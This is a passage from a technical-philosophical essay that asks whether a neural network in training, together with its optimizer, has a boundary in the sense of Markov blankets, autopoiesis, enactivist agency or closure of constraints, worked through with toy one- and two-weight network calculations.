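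To apply this to the network alone, let the interior be the weight w, the passive boundary the input x, and the active boundary the output wx. The momentum m and the target y are in the environment. In deployment, the weight doesn't change, so the environment provides no further information about its next value. During training, the next weight also depends on m and y, which affect it without passing through the input. Suppose that w, x and wx leave sixteen equally likely values for the next weight, and that m and y determine which one occurs. The infiltration into the weight is then 4 bits.

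If the momentum and the gradient calculation are moved inside, and the passive boundary is x and y, then w, m, x and y determine the next w and m, and the environment provides no further information about them. By this measure, the boundary around the network is sound in deployment but leaks during training, and including the optimizer state prevents this. This result is more useful than the one from the graph, where both candidates had a blanket.

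It isn't decisive, though, because we could also stop the leak by putting m and g on the network's passive boundary. Kulveit and colleagues, who compare training to perception, might find that natural. One reason not to do this is that the input and output are also the network's boundary in deployment, whereas m and g exist only during training. But someone asking only about training can ignore deployment.

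The one-weight network has no exfiltration into the momentum, since the optimizer can compute the gradient from the output, the input and the target. Exfiltration does occur in a network with two layers. Suppose the weights are v and w and the output is vwx, with x = 1 and y = 4. If v = 1 and w = 2, the output is 2 and the gradient for v is (2 − 4) × 2 = −4. If v = 2 and w = 1, the output is still 2, but the gradient for v is −2. So the optimizer gets information about the individual weights that the output doesn't contain. In a network with many layers, training with backpropagation leaks in both directions.

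This would be hard to measure, because a single run gives only one value of each variable at each step. We would need many runs with different starting weights and data, and we would have to save the weights, momentum, gradients and examples from all of them. We would also have to fix the precision, because the infiltration could be infinite if the numbers were continuous and the updates deterministic, and on a computer it could depend on how many bits store each number. Rounding everything to the same precision, or adding noise of a known size, would make the scores comparable. Nobody could estimate the joint probabilities of all the weights and momentum values in a network the size of GPT-3, so the realistic place to start is a network with a handful of weights.

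Finally, we would have to combine the scores from different steps, and Critch allows either an average or a maximum. If a network trains for a month and then runs with frozen weights for a year, its average infiltration over the thirteen months is about a thirteenth of what it was during training, assuming equally frequent steps, while its maximum stays the same.

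## Testing for a statistical boundary in a steady state

The free-energy principle requires more than a graph. Friston starts from a system whose states change partly by a fixed rule and partly at random:

dx/dt = f(x) + noise

Here x is the full list of internal, external and blanket states. The system must also have a steady state, in which individual states keep changing but the probability of finding the system in any given condition stays the same. With noisy targets, the one-weight network reaches a steady state in about ninety steps. After that, its starting weight hardly matters, and the weight varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.72.

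The blanket condition (inside and outside are independent given the blanket) applies to these steady-state probabilities, with all three read at the same moment.

Friston usually also assumes that the steady state is nonequilibrium, meaning that a film of the system would look wrong played backwards. The one-weight network meets this condition, because in a reversed film the weight would fall whenever the momentum was positive. However, *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that irreversibility in large-scale recordings doesn't measure heat or energy use, so we learn little from its presence alone. The same is true of irreversibility in the numbers in a computer's memory.

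### From a blanket to an inference

The standard toy example is a mercury thermometer. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr treat the air temperature as external, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb as sensory, the mercury's volume as active and the height of the column as internal. Once the volume is known, the air temperature adds no information about the height, so the blanket condition holds. The height on its own still gives a rough indication of the air temperature.

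In the general argument, each blanket state has an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If we pair these, each average internal state corresponds to a distribution over external states, which Friston interprets as a belief.

The other step is about movement. Noise keeps scattering the states, so in a steady state the fixed rule must on balance carry them back toward more probable conditions. In other words, it reduces the surprisal, −ln p(i, b). The variational free energy is

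F = −ln p(i, b) + D

where D measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution of external states given the blanket. If D stays roughly constant, reducing the surprisal also reduces F, and statisticians do approximate Bayesian inference by reducing F. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) concludes that any particle, meaning internal states plus their blanket, will appear to perform this kind of inference.

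The word "appear" matters because, as Friston, Da Costa and Parr say, we can describe a thermometer either as responding to physical forces or as inferring the temperature. A network that met the conditions could be described in the same two ways, so meeting them wouldn't show that it had a mind. It would still have a boundary in Friston's sense, and we could check which side of it the optimizer is on.

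### The weight and its momentum

We can calculate the steady-state probabilities exactly for the one-weight network. Let η be the step size (0.1), β the momentum factor (0.9) and k the curvature (1), which is how fast the gradient grows as the weight moves away from its best value. Let V be the variance of the weight and M the variance of the momentum.

Since w(t+1) = w(t) + m(t+1), and the weight has the same variance V before and after the step,

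V = V + M + 2 cov(w(t), m(t+1))

The covariance must therefore be −M/2. After the step the weight includes m(t+1), which adds M, so the covariance of w(t+1) with m(t+1) is +M/2. To find the ratio of M to V, we put the momentum's update rule into the first covariance:

−M/2 = βM/2 − ηkV

This gives M/V = 2ηk/(1+β), and the correlation is

±√(ηk / (2(1+β))) = ±√(0.1 / 3.8) ≈ ±0.16

The weight w(t) has a correlation of +0.16 with m(t) and −0.16 with m(t+1). The program updates the momentum before the weight, so either momentum value can be treated as simultaneous with w(t). Either way, the dependence is weak. If the noise is normally distributed, the momentum provides only about 0.02 bits of information about the weight.

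The correlation shrinks with smaller steps and vanishes in the continuous-time limit, where the momentum is the weight's velocity. The spread of the weights would grow if weights above 2 tended to be rising and shrink if they tended to be falling, but in a steady state the spread is constant.

The weight and momentum still affect each other continuously. Resetting the momentum to zero would immediately change how the weight moves, and moving the weight would change the momentum through the gradient. A test for dependence at a single moment misses these effects and would find the two independent even though there is no blanket between them.

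Friston's original paper defined the boundary by which states directly influence which, while later papers defined it by conditional independence. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

### A target that moves

With a fixed target, there is nothing outside for the network to keep track of. Suppose instead that the best weight u wanders at random around 0, and that the network follows it in continuous time:

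du = −u dt + √2 dW

dm = (−m − (w − u)) dt

dw = m dt

In the first line, the random noise dW pushes the target u around while the other term pulls it back toward 0. In the second, the momentum m decays while the gradient w − u pushes it. In the third, the momentum moves the weight w. The target affects the weight only through the momentum, so m is the obvious candidate for a Markov blanket between them.

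In a steady state, the average of every product of two variables stays constant, which gives enough equations to find all the variances and covariances. The variances of u, m and w are 1, 1/3 and 2/3. The covariances of u with m and of u with w are both 1/3, and the covariance of m with w is 0.

Now suppose we know m. Since m and w are uncorrelated, the variance of w is still 2/3 and its covariance with u is still 1/3, but the variance of u drops from 1 to 2/3. The correlation between weight and target is therefore (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, up from 0.41 when the momentum is unknown. If the momentum were a blanket, knowing it would make the weight and target independent instead of more correlated.

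The pairing of internal states with beliefs also fails. Given m, the average target is m, but the average weight is 0 for every m. Very different distributions of the target would all be paired with the same average weight, so by this construction the weight encodes nothing about the target, even though the weight is following the target.

A defender of the theory could object that m was never a proper blanket. Friston's sensory states don't respond directly to internal states, and his active states don't respond directly to external ones, whereas m responds to both w and u. We can fix this by giving the network's output its own variable a, which follows the weight with a delay, da = (w − a) dt, and letting the momentum respond to a instead of w. The output is now active, the momentum sensory, the weight internal and the target external, and Friston allows every influence between them. But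 the correlation between weight and target, given both m and a, is −0.70. Friston also assumes noise on every state. With equal noise on all four variables, the correlation is −0.14, much weaker but still not zero.

Moving the momentum inside, as in candidate B, doesn't produce a blanket either. Here the proposed blanket is a signal s that follows the target u with a delay, ds = (u − s) dt. The momentum responds to s instead of u, and again to the weight w rather than the delayed output. The correlation between w and u, given s, is −0.45.

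| Inside | Blanket | Correlation of w and u given the blanket now | Given its whole past and the starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | m | 0.50 | none |
| w | m and a | −0.70 | none |
| w and m | s | −0.45 | none |

The table assumes noise only on the target. The last column is easiest to check in the first row. The weight is its starting value plus all the movement since, so the starting weight and the whole path of m determine it exactly, and the target adds no information about it. If the weight also had noise, the first row would fail even this test, because the momentum responds to the difference between target and weight, and we could learn something about the two jointly from its path. The other two rows would still pass, provided the starting values inside and outside were independent.

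Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue for the same distinction in general. They see little reason to expect inside and outside to be independent given only the current sensory and active states, and often see reason to expect dependence. Inside and outside are independent, under mild assumptions, given the whole history of those states.

Memory is enough to explain the difference. Someone who closes their eyes still knows where the door is, so their brain state depends on the room in ways that their current retinal state doesn't account for. A network's weights similarly carry traces of past targets, so a network that successfully tracks a moving target should usually fail the same-moment test. That makes the test an odd way to decide whether something is a learning system.

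The whole-history test is more sensible, but it doesn't help us choose between the network alone and the network with its momentum, because both can pass. The result depends mostly on the arrows in the graph of the training run, and any set of variables in that graph has a blanket.

### The technical dispute

In *Some interesting observations*, a reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that restricted influence and conditional independence don't imply each other, and say that the free-energy principle applies only to systems with both. Early versions of the theory didn't make this explicit. On this view, the moving-target examples aren't counterexamples, because the principle doesn't apply to them, but for the same reason we can't use it to find a boundary in them.

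A second disagreement is about D, the gap between the belief and the correct distribution. Friston originally argued that the two become equal. Biehl and his co-authors show that this doesn't follow, because D can stop changing without being zero. They conclude that the Bayesian interpretation lacks sufficient justification, though they don't claim that the general ideas are hopeless. Friston and his co-authors answer that the size of D doesn't matter, because a constant has no effect on how the system moves. They are right about the movement, but if D can be any size, the belief can be arbitrarily wrong, and it is hard to see what calling it an inference adds.

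The reply also discusses a distinction that bears directly on the optimizer. Physicists split the motion of a system in a steady state into two parts. One part moves the system toward more probable states. The other, the solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, roughly as a planet orbits a star. The weight's swing around 2 involves this kind of circulation.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr allow solenoidal flow between internal and active states, and between external and sensory states, but not between those two groups. So if the weight is internal and circulates with the momentum, the momentum must be internal or active. This rules out the second row of the table, where the momentum is sensory, and would put the momentum on the network's side of the boundary, as in candidate B.

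I wouldn't rely much on this argument. The conditions in the reply are sufficient for a blanket, but the reply also mentions other patterns of influence that might produce one. The conditions also assume noise on the weight itself, which ordinary training doesn't add. An optimizer without momentum has no state to put on either side of the blanket. Still, this argument is the closest that the technical literature on the free-energy principle comes to a reason for including the optimizer.

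The restriction also limits how the states can influence each other. An earlier version of the theory excluded solenoidal flow between all the different kinds of state. Biehl and his co-authors proved that the states then form a chain in which sensory states no longer act directly on internal ones. They doubt that "sensory" is still the right word for such states. Friston and his co-authors treat the chain as a special case, which they think may be common in cell-like systems where influences act only over short distances.

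Aguilera and Buckley's doubts about same-moment blankets in linear systems go back to *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021). That paper found that, with weak coupling, both the blanket condition and the restriction on solenoidal flow held only in a very narrow range of cases, which required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. Training also lacks this symmetry. In the moving-target example, the target affects the weight but isn't affected by it.

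They also object that one step in the argument about inference treats the way a system's average state changes as if it were the average of the changes from a given state. This leaves out how the system got there. In the noise-free run of the one-weight network, for example, leftover momentum carried the weight up from 2.06 to 2.51. In the noisy steady state, the average next change when the weight is at 2.06 is about −0.003, which is in the opposite direction and more than a hundred times smaller.

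Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. They compare it to the way neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues think this makes the claim uninformative. Organisms in a population might maximize some measure of fitness on average, but knowing this would do little to help predict what any one of them will do next. I think Aguilera and colleagues have the stronger argument for training, since engineers usually have one run and want to know what that run will do.

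Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most probable state moves. They argue that Aguilera and his co-authors misread the relation between surprisal and free energy, in particular where each reaches its minimum. Their objection affects the reading of internal states as beliefs, but not the calculations that test whether inside and outside are independent.

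It is unclear whether any of this carries over to large networks, because the two sides expect opposite things. Da Costa's thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, written partly with Friston and Heins, reports that its blankets over whole paths often come with same-moment blankets, citing simulations of a "primordial soup" and of sparsely coupled chaotic systems. According to the sparse coupling conjecture, which so far has only partial proofs, a blanket over paths implies a same-moment blanket over states if the system is sufficiently high-dimensional and nonlinear. Aguilera and colleagues instead expect nonlinearity to make such blankets less likely, by entangling inside and outside more deeply.

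The examples with three or four variables don't count against the conjecture, since they are small and linear. The conjecture could still be true of a large, nonlinear network. Someone could test this by training networks of increasing size on a moving target and measuring how much the weights and the target depend on each other, given the momentum and the output. If the conjecture applies to training, this dependence should shrink as the networks grow.

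### Does training have a steady state?

All of these calculations assumed a steady state. Millidge and colleagues note that the theory takes this as an axiom and usually doesn't address whether or how a system reaches one. This leaves a gap when the theory is applied to a training run.

Engineers usually lower the step size during a run. In the one-weight network, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 eventually reduces the weight's variance from 0.51 to 0.05 and its correlation with the momentum from 0.16 to 0.05. If the step size keeps falling, the probabilities keep changing, so there is no steady state. At best, the network stays close to the steady state it would reach if the step size stayed at its current value.

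Even with a constant step size, the run may be too short to reach a steady state. The one-weight network settles in about ninety steps because its curvature is 1. A large network can have directions in which changing the weights barely affects the loss. If the curvature in one direction were a million times smaller, the weight would need about a million steps to close two-thirds of the gap to its best value, which is longer than many training runs. Some parts of a network could be in something like a steady state while others are still approaching one.

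Some directions in weight space never reach a steady state. In a network with output (w₁ + w₂)x, both weights always get the same gradient, so without momentum, weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 stay 0.4 apart. If we add independent noise to each weight, as Friston's conditions require, the difference becomes a random walk whose variance grows without limit. The sum of the weights, and therefore the output, still has a steady state. Large networks often have similar redundancies. In the two-layer network with output vwx, for example, we can double v and halve w without changing the output.

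Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero, could fix this. But then whether the network has a boundary in Friston's sense would depend on a training option that people choose for other reasons. Another option is to describe the network by its outputs, which may settle even when the weights don't. But that gives up the definition of the network as its weights and activations, and the weights are what the optimizer acts on.

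Newer versions of the free-energy principle avoid the problem by working with a system's whole path through time. According to Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, they no longer need a steady state. They start from maximum caliber, a rule that assigns probabilities to the system's possible paths while assuming as little as possible beyond what we know about the system. If we also specify that the system has boundaries of certain kinds, the free-energy principle follows.

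A path-based theory suits a training run much better, because every run has a history even if it never reaches a steady state. But the theory assumes a boundary, so we must decide whether the optimizer is inside it before we can predict how a network with that boundary would behave.

Possati prefers to treat the strength of a blanket as a matter of degree, which fits partial correlations like those in the table. But he defines that strength at each point of a physical space, and it isn't obvious what the space would be for weights and momentum values.

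### Finding boundaries in recorded data

We could let an algorithm look for the inside instead of choosing it by hand. Possati describes one that takes recordings of a system's smallest elements and sorts the elements into internal, boundary and external, without labelled examples. It uses a variational form of expectation maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step estimates which kind each element is, based on a guess at how each kind behaves. The second uses those estimates to improve the guess.

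No one seems to have published an application of this algorithm to a training run. The data would be easy to collect for a small network, but they would have to include the optimizer state, because an algorithm given only the weights can't assign the momentum to anything. Many models are published with only their weights.

The one-weight network would make a good first trial because we know how it works. An algorithm that relied on dependence at a single moment would be unlikely to group the weight with the momentum, since their correlation is only 0.16. One that modelled how the variables change from step to step would find that each helps to predict the other. So before applying an algorithm to a large network, we would need to know which kind of dependence its results reflect.

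## Testing for autopoiesis

A weight and its momentum depend on each other, but that doesn't tell us whether either makes the other, which is what autopoiesis is about. Scientific definitions of life usually list either its ingredients or its typical behaviour, as Beer notes in *A Factory that Makes Itself*. Autopoiesis is instead a claim about how a system is organized, so we can at least ask whether something built out of numbers is organized the same way.

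In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components. They count living things as machines. The components must keep regenerating the network that produced them and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. Because the organization consists of processes, it disappears when those processes stop.

An allopoietic machine produces something other than itself. Maturana and Varela's example is a car, whose parts come from processes that don't depend on how the car runs. An autopoietic machine makes its own boundary, but an observer has to decide where an allopoietic machine ends by choosing what counts as its input and output. We did this for the one-weight network when we chose x as its input and wx as its output.

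A network in training isn't much like a car, though. Its weights depend on how it runs, because the process that produces them uses its forward pass. Maturana and Varela also argue that if a machine's output affects its input through a loop in the environment, the machine and the loop together form a larger machine. The output wx affects the optimizer's next change to w, so by this reasoning the unit in training is the network plus its optimizer. That is about as close as they come to answering the boundary question. But the same reasoning makes one machine out of a thermostat and the room it heats, and nobody thinks that machine produces itself, so the network plus its optimizer still has to be tested for autopoiesis.

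### The simulated cell and the six-point key

In Varela, Maturana and Uribe's 1974 simulation, three kinds of particle move around a flat grid. A catalyst turns particles of substrate into links. Links bond into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate passes through the ring, but the catalyst can't. Now and then a link disintegrates and leaves a gap. The catalyst is still making links inside the ring, and the ring keeps them and the catalyst together, so a loose link may drift into the gap and repair the ring by bonding there.

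When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the simulation, they found that the published rules weren't enough to make it work this way. The 1974 description had left out a rule in the original program, by which existing chains inhibit bonding. They found it only by going through unpublished source code. So even the people who invented the concept couldn't tell from a written description which rules kept their example going, which is a good reason to be careful with verbal arguments about optimizers.

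The 1974 paper also contains a six-point key for deciding whether something is autopoietic. Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, presents the key as a series of questions that ends at the first "no". He considers it the most concise version of the criteria in the core literature, but unclear because its terms come from Maturana and Varela's earlier work. Nobody seems to have applied the key to a network and its optimizer, so the answers below are our own. Candidate A is the network alone, and candidate C adds the optimizer, the gradient computation, the data supply and the hardware.

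| Question | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can we say where the unit stops? | Yes | Yes, once we choose which chips and data to include |
| 2. Does it have components? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Do relations among the components determine how they interact and change? | In a forward pass, yes; in training, something outside A changes the weights | Yes |
| 4. Do the boundary's components form it through their own interactions? | No | No |
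| 5. Do the unit's components produce the boundary's components? | No | No |
| 6. Do they produce all the other components, except permanent ones that production needs? | Only the activations | Arguably |

If we apply the key strictly, both candidates fail by the fourth question. A membrane forms because its molecules stick to one another, but weights have no neighbours in this sense. The program multiplies w by x because an instruction names them both, and engineers could spread the weights of a large network over a thousand chips without changing its output. Whoever wrote the program decided where the network's edge is. According to the key, the boundary in such a case is determined by the observer rather than the unit.

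C does have something a bit like a membrane. The operating system stops other programs from writing to the memory that holds the weights, and a stray write could otherwise ruin the run. We could count the operating system as part of C, but it protects every program on the machine in the same way, and neither the weights nor the optimizer contributes to this protection.

If we use a Markov blanket as the boundary instead, the system makes less of its own boundary as we include more of the optimizer. Over a whole run, the blanket of the weights included the momentum and the gradients, which the network and optimizer produce together, so the system makes part of this boundary itself. The blanket of candidate B contains only inputs and targets, which come from the data.

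In 2024, Nehaniv and a co-author questioned whether autopoiesis requires a boundary in space, using a computational model of self-production partly inspired by dendrites. By contrast, McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, roughly characterizes autopoiesis as collective autocatalysis (a set of chemicals that speed up one another's production) plus separation in space, and says that whatever confines the reactions must itself be a product of them. C fails on his account. If the boundary is optional, the result depends entirely on the sixth question.

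C does fairly well there. The weight helps to produce the gradient, which helps to produce the momentum, which helps to produce the next weight. This loop doesn't produce the update rule, the loss function or the chips, but the key makes an exception for "necessary permanent constitutive components". The simulated cell needs this exception too, since nothing in it makes the catalyst. The sixth question also requires every component to take part in producing others, so we would have to drop the value of the loss from C. Computing the gradient (wx − y)x doesn't use the number ½(wx − y)², which engineers record mainly to see how training is going.

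However, the argument relies heavily on this exception. It covers only one particle in the simulated cell, but in C it covers practically all the machinery, so the system produces only the numbers passing through it.

### Does an update produce a weight?

It is also unclear whether C produces even those numbers. On a chip, an update may just overwrite the number in an existing memory cell. The cell was made in a factory and would still hold some number if training had never started. Each update looked like the production of a new weight in the graph of a training run because w(5) and w(6) were separate variables there.

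Maturana and Varela's wording gives some support to the first reading. Their definition counts transformation as a kind of production, and the fifth point of the key allows a system to make its boundary by transforming components it produced earlier. The weights result from a chain of transformations that began with their random starting values. If the procedure that drew those values is part of C, C has produced every weight it has ever had.

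But almost any change of state is a transformation. When a cell attaches a phosphate group to a protein, it changes what the protein does, but a biologist wouldn't say that the cell had produced the protein. If the network's components are physical, the better reading is that the optimizer likewise changes the state of the memory cells without producing them. If the components are numbers, a weight is nothing more than its value, so the optimizer produces a new weight whenever it changes the value.

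C fails the test on either reading. On the first, it can pass the sixth point but still fails the fourth and fifth, and on the second it fails all three. But artificial life researchers have long disputed whether numbers can be components at all.

### Simulation and the real thing

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden holds that autopoiesis allows artificial life made of chemicals but rules out strong artificial life, the idea that something inside a computer could literally be alive. McMullin (2004), in *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, writes instead of the "computational realisation" of autopoiesis. In a 1997 paper, he and Varela say that their program exhibits autopoietic organization.

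*Autopoiesis and Cognition* can be used to argue both for and against calling a training run autopoietic. Maturana and Varela say that a machine's components can be anything, provided the right relations hold between them, which seems to allow numbers. They also say that an autopoietic system in physical space is alive. So a program might be autopoietic in the space of its own numbers without being alive. This compromise is reasonable, but it makes calling a training run autopoietic a much weaker claim.

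Even people who accept computational autopoiesis may not have an example of it. In 2000, McMullin reviewed several artificial systems, including a version of the simulated cell that Varela and his colleagues designed to illustrate the concept. He concluded, in a passage quoted by the blog post *keywords spatial, autopoiesis* (2002), that none of them should qualify as properly autopoietic. He wasn't sure whether this was because most had other purposes or because autopoiesis is more elusive than collective autocatalysis. If the simulated cell doesn't clearly pass, it isn't surprising that a training run doesn't either.

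In 2004, Paul Bourgine and John Stewart defined an autopoietic system as one that produces the components that reproduce it and regulates the boundary conditions it needs to keep existing. They treated a three-dimensional automaton, a program that updates the cells of a grid, as a minimal example. C wouldn't meet this definition either, because it needs power, cooling and memory, and the update rule affects none of them. However, Bourgine (2010) argues that a system can be cognitive without being autopoietic, and vice versa. He defines a cognitive system as one whose sensory inputs trigger actions in a way that satisfies a condition for its viability. So failing the key wouldn't by itself show that a network isn't cognitive.

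The Game of Life is the most useful comparison for the memory-cell problem. It is a grid of squares that are either live or dead. A live square stays live if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead square becomes live if it has exactly three. The glider, a pattern of five live squares, returns to the same shape after four steps, one square further along the diagonal. *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (Beer, 2004) examined the glider in autopoietic terms.

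When a glider produces a live square, it only changes the value of a square that was already there. Anyone who accepts this as production has no good reason to deny that an optimizer produces weights.

But a glider can also fall apart. If it runs into another pattern, the next step may not reproduce it. A network in ordinary training keeps the same number of weights, connected in the same way, whatever their values. If the step size in the one-weight network were above 3.8, the weight would swing more and more widely until the computer could no longer store it, and the program would keep applying the same update rule to the result. Maturana and Varela distinguish organizations that stay constant because they are static from those that maintain a set of relations while their components change. The glider is at least a candidate for the second kind, whereas C's organization stays the same because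 nobody edits the program.

A defender of C has one advantage over a defender of the simulated cell. The ring of links in the 1974 program represents a membrane, so it is reasonable to object that no membrane is actually there. The weights in a training run don't represent weights somewhere else. The optimizer actually changes them, and the network behaves differently afterwards. "It's only a simulation" is therefore a poor objection to calling a training run autopoietic. A better objection is that the run doesn't produce the things it would need to produce.

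A precise theory of what those things are would help. The 2025 thesis *Biological Organisation and Viability* builds on Beer's 2020 mathematical theory of autopoiesis in the Game of Life, and argues that each model of this kind needs its own rigorous theory. Riegl and Thill's *Autopoiesis meets mechanistic computation* comes closer to ordinary computing. It takes the point of view of an autopoietic observer to analyse a logic gate built in the Game of Life, as part of an argument that autopoietic theory and computation are compatible. No comparable theory seems to exist for training a neural network.

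### Weight decay and precariousness

Enactivists often add the condition that the parts of a living system must be precarious, meaning they would decay if the system stopped maintaining them. Weights in a saved file don't seem precarious, since the file can sit on a disk for years. During training, however, many procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Engineers use it mainly because it tends to help a network do better on new examples.

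With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each update multiplies the weight by

1 − 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.99997

A weight that receives no gradient halves in about 23,100 updates, and about 5% of it is left after 100,000. Only weights that the gradients keep pushing away from zero stay large.

Training with weight decay does look like maintenance. Suppose each update also removes 1% of the weight in the one-weight network. With no noise in the targets, the weight now settles at about 1.98 instead of 2, and the momentum never dies away. Each update removes 0.0198 and the momentum adds it back. The weight stays constant, as it did without decay, but now only because the loss and the repair are equal.

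The case gets stronger with two layers. Take the network with output vwx, where x = 1 and y = 4, and leave out momentum to keep things simple. The gradients are

for v: (vw − 4)w

for w: (vw − 4)v

Each weight's gradient contains the other weight, so each helps maintain the other. If the decay is λ and the two weights start out equal and positive, they settle where vw = 4 − λ, which is 3.9 when λ = 0.1. If λ is more than 4, far more than anyone would use, both weights shrink toward zero and the gradients shrink with them, so the repair weakens as the weights decay. Once both are exactly zero, no gradient can restart them. The network has something like a condition for staying alive, and its components depend on one another to meet it.

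The optimizer imposes the decay itself, but that isn't enough to dismiss the case, because any decay in a simulation has to be programmed in. The 1974 program also imposes the disintegration of links on its simulated cell.

The important difference from a cell is that a network's weights don't decay when their maintenance stops. If we remove the catalyst from the simulated cell and keep the program running, its links keep disintegrating and nothing replaces them. A bacterium's molecules also keep breaking down after its metabolism stops. But when the optimizer stops, the decay stops too, because maintenance and decay are part of the same update, so a weight of 1.98 stays at 1.98. Bacteria in a laboratory freezer don't fall apart either, but that is because the freezer prevents their decay, whereas the weights' decay has already stopped and they need no such protection.

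The arithmetic allows us to count weight decay as part of the environment, but the only reason to separate it from the rest of the update rule would be to make the system precarious. With that split, the rest of the optimizer would work inside the system against decay from outside, and the weights would shrink if the optimizer stopped. But an engineer can set the decay to zero and the network will usually still train, whereas a bacterium can't turn off the breakdown of its own parts.

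Weights can also decay physically, without anyone intending it. The main memory of most computers holds each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away in a fraction of a second unless a circuit refreshes it. Weights in this kind of memory really are precarious while the computer is running. The refresh circuit belongs to the hardware in C, so C contains the process that maintains them. But the circuit would refresh random numbers just as well, and neither the weights nor the gradients help to keep it working.

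So weight decay doesn't make C precarious. It makes the weights need upkeep within the calculation, but only while the process that maintains them is also damaging them.

### Whose standard does the network have to meet?

The most detailed enactivist assessment of language models, by Barandiaran and Almendros (posted in 2024, published in a journal in 2025), uses three conditions for agency instead of the six-point key. Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and to distinguish itself from its environment in doing so. Normativity requires the system's standards to come from what it needs to keep existing. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its actions, regulating its exchanges with the environment by its own standards. For example, a nurse's care for a hospital patient is good by the patient's own standards, but it isn't the patient's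 action.

They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. People and tools keep a model in existence, and its operation is not precarious. It reacts to prompts, but it gets partway to being the source of what it does when its output is fed back in as input, especially in software that gives it tools and memory.

They don't test the model and its optimizer as a unit, which matters for one of their reasons, that a language model isn't directly affected by its own activity. That's true of a deployed model's weights, but not of a network in training.

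C also fails the test of individuality, for the reasons discussed with the key. C does include the calculation of the loss, which Barandiaran and Almendros call extrinsic, but normativity requires a standard that comes from the system's own needs, and being inside the system isn't enough. The optimizer runs equally well with a loss of 2 or 2 million, while a bacterium that keeps swimming away from sugar eventually starves. Engineers may well cancel a run with a loss of 2 million, but they belong to candidate D. On interactional asymmetry, C in ordinary training probably does worse than a deployed chatbot, since it has no influence on which example comes next.

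C's best chance in their framework is a passage where they allow that a system can individuate itself through behaviour as well as metabolism, as a network of habits that sustain themselves by being exercised. A weight under weight decay is a little like a habit, because it fades unless the network's activity keeps producing gradients that support it. But someone with a habit of going to the café keeps ending up in cafés, which strengthens the habit, whereas a network training on fixed text gets the same text whatever it does. The comparison works better for reinforcement learning, where the network's actions affect what it learns from.

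Maturana and Varela wouldn't have made normativity a condition. They held that purposes belong to an observer's description of a machine, and that living systems, being autopoietic machines, have none. A system could therefore be autopoietic in their sense without having standards of its own. C fails their test because of what it doesn't produce, regardless of where its loss function comes from.

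Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and, separately, whether the criteria of success come from the system itself. They answer no to both questions for supervised learning, where people provide the right answers, and for large language models. Reinforcement learning does better on the first question, because the agent judges its behaviour by the rewards that follow, but the reward function still comes from outside. Some methods reward an agent for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, which makes the standard less dependent on people. Even so, Rafiee and Sutton find that full autonomy in the enactive sense has not been achieved.

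Only their first answer depends on which candidate is chosen, because C computes the error at every step and A doesn't. Including the optimizer makes the evaluation internal but gives the system no stake in the result.

Rafiee and Sutton also ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest it could mean maintaining battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence. Weight decay affects only learned competence, which training then has to maintain. If training fails to maintain it, the chips still run and draw the same power.

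## Testing for organizational closure

A network and its optimizer fail the test for autopoiesis mainly because of what they don't produce. Varela's organizational closure is a weaker requirement, because the parts must depend on each other but don't have to physically produce each other. Varela could therefore call a nervous system closed, because each neuron's activity depends on that of others, even though neurons don't make one another. A weight and its momentum seem to depend on each other in a similar way.

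The phrase "depends on" is too broad. Clouds depend on the sea and the sea depends on rain, but the water cycle is not an organism. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) argues that the theory of autopoiesis never explains precisely how closure in living things differs from such loops, and it offers a stricter definition of closure.

### Constraints that maintain one another

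Montévil and Mossio first distinguish processes from constraints. A constraint changes how a process goes without being changed by it. Blood vessels, for example, constrain the flow of oxygen. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse through the body. The vessels keep their shape while the oxygen travels from the lungs to the cells. Over longer periods, new vessels grow and old ones change, so the vessels are a constraint only on the shorter time scale.

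In general, C is a constraint on a process at time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently under the influence of C.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, at time scale τ.

An enzyme meets both conditions because it returns to its original form by the end of the reaction, even though it changes shape while bound to another molecule.

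Most constraints wear out, so something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second constrains a process that produces the features the first needs to work. For example, enzymes depend on ribosomes, which assemble proteins without being consumed.

A set of constraints is closed if every member depends directly on another member and helps to produce or maintain another. "Directly" means, roughly, that the other member acts on the last process in the chain that produces or maintains the dependent one. Montévil and Mossio also require that the set can't be split into two closed sets, so that two unrelated organisms don't count as one system.

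They illustrate this with five constraints. Three maintain one another and form the system. A fourth depends on these three but maintains none of them, and the fifth helps maintain the three but doesn't depend on them. The fourth and fifth belong to the environment, however strongly they interact with the system. So something can be essential to a system and still be outside it, and this may be true of an optimizer.

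### What Adam remembers

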